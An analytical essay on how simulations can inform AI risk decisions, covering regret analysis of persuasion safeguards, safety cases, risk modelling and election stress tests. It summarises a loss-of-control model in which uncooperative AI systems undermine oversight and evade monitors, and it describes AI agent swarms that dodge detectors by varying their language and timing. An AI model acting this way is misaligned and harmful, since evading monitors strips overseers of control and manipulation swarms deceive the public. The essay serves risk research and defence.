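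The bureau already had a monthly simulation of the river and its 12 main reservoirs. The study team used it to find out when current management would fail, for instance by letting Lake Mead drop below an elevation of 1,000 feet. The lower part of the basin was vulnerable if the long-term flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. This finding was valuable partly because states with different views of climate change could agree on it.

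The team then tested four packages of measures such as conservation, desalination and wastewater reuse. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years, and added the next most cost-effective measure if the readings were too low. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures protected it less well but cost at most $5.25 billion.

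Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, report that urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. The states went ahead with measures they were unlikely to regret in any future and postponed the more expensive choices. The study therefore affected the decision without settling which forecast was right.

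It found no plan that always worked. Even the adaptive packages led to too little investment in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. The river is also easier to model and monitor than an influence campaign, because engineers know how water moves between reservoirs and anyone can read the level of a lake.

### Regret across three fits

The three fits to the same past campaign show how the method could work for persuasion. In all three, the campaign persuaded 100,000 people, but the amount people talked differs. Suppose a new AI raises p by 10%, and a regulator can either halve the campaign's direct audience or require a safeguard that cuts p by 20%.

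An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available option in that future. The table shows the number of people won over, and its last column gives each option's largest regret.

| Option | m = 2.5 | m = 40 | m = 90 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 113,000 | 183,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,058,000 |
| Halve E | 56,000 | 92,000 | 550,000 | 508,000 |
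| Cut p by 20% | 85,000 | 59,000 | 42,000 | 29,000 |

If m is 2.5, halving the audience is the better choice, and cutting p instead has a regret of 29,000 people. If m is 90, cutting p is better, and halving the audience has a regret of 508,000. Cutting p has the smaller maximum regret, so a regulator who wants to limit the worst mistake would choose it, and doesn't need to assign probabilities to the fits to decide this. Cutting p also keeps the total below 200,000 in all three fits.

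The calculation counts only the people persuaded. Using both safeguards would leave at most 43,000 people persuaded, so choosing between them matters only because safeguards have drawbacks. Making an AI less persuasive might also make it worse at persuading someone to see a doctor, and a full analysis would include that loss.

### Provisional limits, signposts and staged release

A regulator could derive a provisional limit in the same way. Allowing a new AI to be at most 5% more persuasive than the one in the past campaign keeps the total below 200,000 in all three fits. To make the limit provisional, the regulator would state in advance what evidence would change it.

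Planners call such evidence a signpost, and the value that prompts action a trigger. In the Colorado study, the signposts were lake levels and river flow. For persuasion, a good signpost is the share of converts who heard the message directly from the campaign, because the fits disagree about it so strongly. A developer could look for it during a staged release, in which the model first becomes available on a small scale. Suppose the new AI is 10% more persuasive and the release is small enough to keep a campaign's direct audience to 100,000 people:

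| m | People won over | Share who heard directly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11,000 | 78% |
| 40 | 18,000 | 12% |
| 90 | 110,000 | 1% |

The total stays below the limit in every case. An accurate survey of a few hundred converts could tell the cases apart. If the share is near 78%, the developer could expand the release and the regulator could relax the limit. If it is 12%, the developer should add the safeguard before expanding, since the full campaign would come within 17,000 people of the limit. If it is 1%, the release should stop.

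The plan works only if the company can control the model's reach. It can limit accounts on its own service, but it can't recall weights it has published. Investigators also have to find a campaign before they can survey the people it persuaded, and an operator who knows the plan might wait for the full release.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested how informative a signpost can be in a 2026 model of a different risk, loss of control over AI. The model divides the AI labour that builds later AI systems into cooperative work, which supports human oversight, and uncooperative work, which undermines it. Uncooperative work can reproduce itself, and developers also create some by accident, while monitoring and repair reduce it. EleutherAI counts a future as high-risk if the uncooperative share passes 10%, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. On its central estimates, the share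 starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. Halving the accident rate, roughly tripling monitoring or making repairs six times as fast would each keep the share below 10%.

The signpost is the rate of misbehaviour that developers observe when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. Of the futures that EleutherAI sampled, 35% ended well. The share was 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today, and 29% among those where it was higher. These figures imply that a rule to intervene whenever the rate had risen would trigger intervention in almost nine in ten of the bad futures, but also in about two thirds of the good ones. Waiting until AI contributed five times as much as people would lower the share of good futures that triggered intervention to about half, but leave less time to act.

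A reassuring reading is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because every good path in the sample had a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's. The percentages also depend on inputs that nobody has measured. For example, EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative systems are twice as good at evading monitors as cooperative ones are at building them, and says it has no strong reason to rule out a factor of ten. The model is more useful for comparing signposts and finding out what to measure than for estimating the chance of a good outcome.

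### Whether the analyst decides the answer

Critics can object that the analyst decides the result by choosing which futures to include. If the analyst replaces the fit in which m is 90 with the one in which nobody passes the message on and p was originally 10%, the largest regret in the regret table becomes 32,000 for halving the audience and 33,000 for cutting p. This reverses the recommendation, although every fit still matches the past campaign exactly.

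One reply is that the analyst can report the value of m at which the recommendation changes. Among all the fits to that campaign, cutting p leaves fewer people won over whenever m is above about 21. Someone who disagrees with the analyst's range can then argue about whether m is above 21, which is much easier to answer than what m is exactly.

Analysts can also search for futures that would prove them wrong. An early application of robust decision making compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology, using an agent-based model of how new technologies spread. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the study considered 1,611 futures. All of them reproduced the economic and energy history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies did best unless climate damage was small and technologies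 spread easily. The researchers then used a computer to search unexplored input values for plausible counterexamples and found none. Such a search guards well against choosing too narrow a range of input values, but it can't find a mechanism that the model leaves out.

Adding a mechanism can make the choice of safeguard depend on the criterion. Suppose a more persuasive AI does not make people any more persuasive when they repeat its argument. All three fits then give 110,000 people with no safeguard, 55,000 if the audience is halved and 88,000 if p is cut. With the original versions, that makes six futures. Halving the audience is better in four of them, so it is preferred if the criterion is being best in the most futures. Cutting p still has the smaller maximum regret, and it stays below the limit in all six futures, compared with five for halving the audience.

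A regulator's choice of criterion depends on how much it matters to avoid a very bad outcome, and the regulator cannot calculate that. An analyst can show the result under each criterion and leave the choice to whoever is accountable for it.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such value judgements can change a recommendation. Members of the public had proposed measures against three harms from generative AI in the media, including 31 against political manipulation. Those 31 alone can be combined in more than two billion ways, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best combinations found so far. For each combination, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force, and a model then rated how severe and widespread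 the harm was. The algorithm weighed the improvement against experts' estimates of cost and the public's support for each measure.

With equal weights, it usually chose only one measure. When only harm counted, it chose 11 on average, including some that the experts considered unworkable. One measure against manipulation, transparency from technology companies about how they collect and use data, appeared in 69% of the final combinations. A policymaker might take that as a sign that it suits people with different priorities.

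Barnett and colleagues offer their results as a starting point for deliberation, and the results are suitable for that, but they are not evidence that the measure works. Barnett and colleagues stress that their ratings concern perceived harm, and the people whose ratings they used to develop the rating model agreed very little (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The method varies the weights that people put on different goals, whereas robust decision making would also vary how well each measure works and how far a campaign spreads.

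Another objection is that extreme futures have too much influence on the choice of policy. The regret of 508,000 comes from a single future, in which m is 90 and R is 0.99. A regulator who always prepared for the worst case might impose costly safeguards against something that will never happen. Some analysts therefore prefer the option whose regret stays below a tolerable level in the most futures, which gives less weight to any one extreme.

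Analysts can also calculate how likely the extreme future would have to be to change the decision. Suppose halving the audience is better by 33,000 people in every other future, its largest advantage in any of the six. Cutting p still gives the lower expected total if the extreme future is more than about 6% likely. A follow-up to the Colorado study used similar reasoning and found that if a severe decline in the river's supply was about 30% likely, the measures being considered would probably not be enough.

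This brings probability back into the decision, but the regulator only has to judge whether it is above or below 6%. Even with half the audience, the extreme future requires 50 million people to hear the message for the first time. A regulator in a country of 20 million can rule that out, and the two safeguards are then so close that it could reasonably choose between them on cost. In a larger country the extreme future is harder to dismiss, since one advertisement that Watts and colleagues studied had an R of 0.97. A regulator there would have good reason to cut p first and reconsider once somebody had measured m.

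## What a simulation can be evidence for in safety cases and horizon scanning

A developer that wants to release an AI model before anyone has measured m must justify the decision with whatever evidence it has. Google does this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Safety engineers now also write safety cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A simulation could contribute to a safety case in several ways, some of which require much less accuracy than others.

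### How a safety case is built

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a notation made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a developer claims that it could take a model offline within seven days of discovering a new kind of attack. Its evidence is a successful drill, and its argument is that a real emergency would go much like the drill. A reason to doubt any part of this is called a defeater, and there are three types:

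- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a real incident in which the shutdown took ten days.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because nobody timed the drill properly.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. If staff would ignore the procedure under pressure, even a perfect drill is poor evidence about a real emergency.

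The developer tries to resolve each defeater by changing the system or the safety case, and then judges whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

For manipulation, the main claim might be "Releasing this model will not cause severe harm through manipulation." Honest persuasion would not count. Suppose a regulator treats the harm as severe once a single campaign has won over 200,000 people by manipulation. The developer could then divide the main claim into five smaller ones:

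| Claim | Possible support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The message wins over at most 2% of the people who hear it | Experiments on people | Operators find a way around the safeguards |
| A campaign can reach at most a million people directly | Limits on accounts | One operator secretly runs many accounts |
| Such a campaign wins over fewer than 200,000 people in total | A spread estimate | People talk about the message more than the estimate assumes |
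| Harm below that number is not severe | The regulator's judgement | A few thousand votes decide a close election |
| The company will notice if any of this changes | Monitoring and drills | The campaign moves to private groups |

In the toy model, the claim about the total is true as long as m is below 45.

The main claim depends on all five claims, so one weak claim limits the whole case. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case for cyberattacks and found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in every part. If the manipulation claims are independent, a developer who is 99% confident in four of them but only 70% confident in the spread estimate would have 67% confidence overall. Such figures are more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether a system is safe, and many safety engineers distrust them. Barrett and colleagues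 cite interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom viewed quantifying confidence positively.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) proposes a safety case framework for manipulation, but the framework covers models that a company uses internally, so it doesn't deal with persuasion that spreads through a society.

### A simulation as the only support for a limit on harm

The most demanding use of a simulation would be as the sole evidence that a campaign will win over fewer than 200,000 people. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim without arguing why the evidence supports it. A developer who attached only a simulator's output would make the same mistake. The developer would need to show that simulated people repeat and accept claims about as often as real people do, which no experiment has shown yet.

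If there is a 10% chance that the developer's range for m or its equations are badly wrong, running the simulation a million times would not reduce that chance.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led by researchers at Oxford, questions whether safety cases suit this sort of risk. Engineers designed them for mature technical systems, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. The review warns that they may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe effects. A simulated upper limit on manipulation would carry this danger, because the people relying on it would have no way of knowing what the simulator had left out.

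### A simulation as one link in a larger risk model

A developer could instead use the simulation for one number in a longer calculation. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Most of them work at the research organisation SaferAI, which has also published a procedure for doing this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed it using cyberattacks:

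1. Choose the scenarios. Combining their lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possibilities, so they keep a small set of the most important.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
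4. Choose measurable signs of what an AI model can do. So far these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two.
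6. Draw values from the experts' ranges many times and calculate the yearly damage for each draw.

The result could be a statement such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year", which a regulator can compare directly with a risk threshold.

Murray and colleagues believe the procedure would also work for harmful manipulation, because manipulation also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, for which SaferAI has built nine models, and nobody appears to have published a manipulation model built this way. They do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

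That exclusion may cover much of what people fear from manipulation. A fraudster who uses AI to talk pensioners out of their savings fits the procedure well, since the fraud has distinct steps and a known financial loss. A political campaign whose converts persuade their friends depends on a cascade, which the procedure excludes. A social simulation might fill this gap by estimating how many people each successful campaign wins over. If five operators each ran four campaigns a year, and each campaign had a 10% chance of reaching a million people, about two would succeed each year. If the simulation estimated that each success persuaded 100,000 people, the total would be 200,000 people a year.

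In this calculation, incident records could eventually provide the number of campaigns, and an outsider could see which numbers came from the simulator. But the factors are multiplied together, so if the simulated total is ten times too low, the final estimate will also be ten times too low.

Expert review would also be less effective than it is for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. An expert on persuasion would probably notice if someone changed p from 2% to 20%, but would have little basis for objecting if someone changed m from 40 to 20. To save time, Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as the experts. If a developer did this for manipulation, language models would generate both the simulated population and the judgements about it,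 and the two could share the same mistakes.

The procedure treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as unrelated, although success may attract more attackers. Suppose 10 attackers run one campaign each in a year when the chance of success is 10%, and 50 do in a year when it is 50%. The expected number of successes is 1 in the first year and 25 in the second, an average of 13. Multiplying the average number of attackers (30) by the average chance of success (30%) gives only 9.

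Rare, very large campaigns cause a bigger error. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately. In the toy model, suppose m is 30 for one campaign, 40 for another and 49 for a third. The campaigns persuade 50,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 people, or about 383,000 on average. Putting the average m into the formula instead gives about 97,000.

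*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes risk modelling for advanced AI as nascent compared with other safety-critical industries. It lists manipulation among the diffuse societal harms, which are difficult to combine with economic damage or physical injuries in one judgement. It also warns that a single number can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. The review finds it unclear how to express a risk that comes from a family of interacting scenarios, whether with one measure or several. Guidance on using risk analysis results in a safety case is also underdeveloped. Murray and colleagues suggest using these results to support the claim that a developer has identified and estimated the main hazards. A simulation could help support that claim even if it couldn't show that the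 harm will stay below a limit.

### A simulation as a source of defeaters

Severe harm in a simulated campaign doesn't by itself refute a safety claim, because the harm may come from a fault in the model of society. Some would let a simulation count against a safety claim but not for it, because one route to severe harm is enough to refute the claim that there is none, whereas a developer who wants to establish the claim has to rule out every route. Software testing has the same asymmetry, since one crash proves that a program has a bug but a thousand successful runs don't prove that it has none, though testers run the real program rather than a model of it.

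Simulations are therefore better at undercutting a safety claim than at rebutting it. Suppose the developer has measured an average m of 40 and argues that a campaign will win over only 100,000 people. An outside team builds a simulation in which 95% of people tell 30 others about the message and 5% tell 230, so the average m is still 40. If the operator reaches people at random, the total is still 100,000. But if the operator chooses its audience so that 30% of the people it reaches directly are those who tell 230 others, the total rises to 200,000. The simulation shows that an average m of 40 is not enough to establish the developer's claim, though it doesn't prove that the higher total will occur.

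Whether simulated harm is more informative than its absence depends on the simulator's errors. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that releasing a model would be harmful, and they can use either of two simulators. The cautious one rarely produces a harmful campaign, perhaps because developers trained its language model to be harmless. The alarmist one produces them easily. (All the figures are invented.)

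| Simulator | Chance of simulated harm if the release is harmful | Chance of simulated harm if the release is safe | Reviewers' estimate if harm appears | Reviewers' estimate if no harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| Alarmist | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |

If a simulator rarely predicts harm, a prediction of harm is a serious warning, but a prediction of no harm hardly matters. The reverse is true of a simulator that predicts harm too readily. Nobody knows the error rates of real influence simulators, and measuring them would require a set of past releases whose effects researchers already understood.

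A better reason for the asymmetry is that when a simulation shows harm, reviewers can check the steps that led to it. For example, they can test whether well-connected people tell 230 others and whether an operator could find those people. When a simulation shows no harm, there is no particular step to check.

The International AI Safety Report has cited a related proposal to review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Reviewers can record a simulated route to harm as a defeater in the safety case itself, so it doesn't need a separate document.

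### What makes a simulated route credible

Critics can object that a modeller can get a simulator to produce almost any result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that researchers who simulate people with these models must make many choices, any of which may greatly affect the output. An opponent of the release could set m to 60, so that the campaign grows until it runs out of people. The developer could reply with an m of 20 and a total of 33,000.

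This objection is serious if reviewers look only at the total, but weaker if they examine the route step by step. The example with well-connected people uses the developer's own values for p and the average m, so the developer can't dismiss it as an extreme assumption. There is also some reason to think an operator could carry it out, since *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents could map social networks on a large scale and position themselves for the greatest effect. The weakest step is the assumption that well-connected people are as easy to persuade as everyone else. If an experiment found that they were only half as easy to persuade, the total would fall to about 86,000, and the developer would have answered the defeater.

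A language-model simulation needs further checks. The route should still appear when the modeller changes the language model or the format of the personas. The instructions shouldn't produce the result by themselves, as they partly did in the fake news study where agents were told to favour information they agreed with. The modeller should also report how many settings they tried. Searching thousands of settings for a harmful one is a sensible way to look for defeaters, but finding one is no evidence that such campaigns are common.

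### Horizon scanning

A simulation can also be useful outside any safety case. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for possible future threats, made before anyone can estimate their likelihood. A typical scan has five steps:

1. A team collects possible threats from research, incident reports and interviews.
2. It merges duplicates and removes threats that are already well known.
3. Experts score the remaining threats separately, often for novelty and seriousness, then discuss them and score them again.
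4. The team works out how the highest-scoring threats might develop.
5. Someone takes responsibility for studying or monitoring each one, and the team returns to the rest in the next scan.

The ecologist William Sutherland and colleagues have run a scan of this kind for nature conservation every year since 2009. Their first list of 15 issues included microplastic pollution.

For AI manipulation, simulations could suggest new threats in the first step or help to develop them in the fourth. Researchers could then test some of these scenarios ethically. For the scenario about well-connected people, they could give a harmless message to people who run large online groups and ask them to keep diaries of whom they tell. They couldn't ethically run a months-long campaign to destroy trust in an election authority, but a platform could watch for early signs of a real one, such as groups of new accounts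 that all befriend the same local organisers.

#### Stress tests before an election

Schroeder and colleagues are concerned about swarms of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Today's detectors flag accounts that behave suspiciously alike. A swarm could avoid them by varying its language and posting times.

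Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors on simulated swarms. Researchers would build an artificial network that copies a platform's pattern of connections, posting rhythm and content recommendations, then add AI agents and use the resulting activity to adjust the detectors. Schroeder and colleagues also want AI companies to submit their models to standard persuasion stress tests, and they hope to have such defences working before major political events. An election authority could ask platforms to repeat the tests before every election.

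Simulations are much better suited to testing a detector than to estimating spread, because researchers know which accounts they added and can count how many the detector finds. They don't need to know whether the swarm persuades anyone. But they also have to test the detector on real accounts. Suppose a platform has 10 million real accounts and 5,000 in a swarm, and a detector finds 90% of the swarm but wrongly flags 1% of real accounts. It would flag 4,500 swarm accounts and 100,000 real ones. During an election, many of those real accounts might belong to people legitimately campaigning together.

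Schroeder and colleagues go too far when they suggest that simulation may be "the only reliable window" into how swarms behave. A detector adjusted to simulated swarms may miss a real one that works differently, and they expect attackers to adapt. They also hope that repeated tests will reveal the limits of a swarm's persuasive power, but this would require simulated people to respond as real people do. The international observatory they propose, which would publish verified reports of influence campaigns, could supply some of the data needed to check simulations against reality.

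#### Emergency planners

For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), Li, Das and Shirado worked with a university's emergency planners for 16 months. Because the planners were worried about misinformation, the researchers first showed them a simulation of 100 students reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The planners agreed the problem was important but doubted the simulation was useful, since they couldn't check it against real behaviour. Much of the real conversation would take place in private channels or among people overseas.

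Li's team and the planners then chose something they could observe, the crowd at the annual graduation ceremony. An early version had 500 agents and a simplified stadium. The planners immediately pointed out that none of the agents had a disability. When Li's team watched the real ceremony, they found that more than half the people there were family and friends, whom they had left out of the simulation. They also found that the worst congestion came from students looking for their families. The final version, with about 13,000 agents, reproduced the usual congestion, and its crowd took around 20 minutes to leave, about as long as the real one.

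The planners now trusted the simulation enough to test emergencies in it. Opening an extra exit reduced the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the volunteers who direct people made little difference. The university began reviewing whether the exit was feasible, and the planners adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different emergencies.

Li and colleagues conclude that simulations are most likely to be worth the effort when there is a recurring event to observe and the people using the results can act on them and discuss outcomes in practical terms. They say online misinformation often lacks these conditions. Researchers could still start with something routine, such as a public health message, and compare its real and simulated spread before moving on to manipulation.

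The planners trusted the simulation, which had matched an ordinary crowd going home, but nobody had validated it against people fleeing a bomb threat. The study also did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

#### Vivid scenarios

The main danger of using simulations in horizon scanning is that people may mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one. A language-model simulation can produce named characters, arguments between neighbours and a day-by-day account of how a town lost faith in its election. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less probable, because the whole story happens only if every detail does.

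Li and colleagues saw that their simulated agents still behaved plausibly when the setting lacked important details, which made it hard for planners to tell when the results were relevant to a real decision.

Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 American election, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A simulation that spread the same posts evenly among users could have made the campaign look far more influential. A team can reduce this risk by recording which steps of a scenario have evidence and by giving decision-makers several scenarios, including some in which the campaign fails.

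Horizon scans that use simulations can miss threats that simulated people are unlikely to act out, so simulations should add to the list of threats that experts and investigators produce and never be a reason to remove one.

### Whether to admit simulations now

Developers will keep releasing AI models whether or not anyone has a validated simulator. If reviewers refuse to consider simulations, they will rely on experiments that leave out how people pass messages on to others, or on experts whose assumptions are harder to inspect. Nuclear safety offers a precedent for starting with imperfect models. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of serious reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and in early 1979 the commission withdrew its support for some of the findings. But the study had found that small failures contributed more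 to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident later that year began with small failures.

The precedent supports using simulations to find weaknesses more than trusting their totals. Nuclear engineers also had records of how often pumps and valves failed, while influence modellers have no comparable records for m.

The strongest reason for excluding simulations is that they could make a weak safety case look thorough. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. A developer could spend months on a simulator with 100,000 agents and present its results just before release, when it is too late to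 change the AI model much. Reviewers might then pay more attention to the simulator than to the measurements missing from the safety case.

This is a good reason to reject simulated totals as evidence that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to ignore a specific route to harm, because a developer who takes the route seriously has to run an experiment or add a safeguard. This works only if reviewers refuse to accept a second simulation as an answer. Otherwise, the developer could respond to every defeater by adjusting its own simulator until the harm disappeared.

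That rule would also let opponents of a release delay it easily, since someone can invent a harmful simulation in an afternoon, while testing it on people may take months. Reviewers would need to choose which routes to test in experiments. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they would damage the safety case, how likely they are to be correct, and how much work they would take to resolve. The route through well-connected people would rank high, because it would double the total and researchers could test its weakest step with a harmless message.
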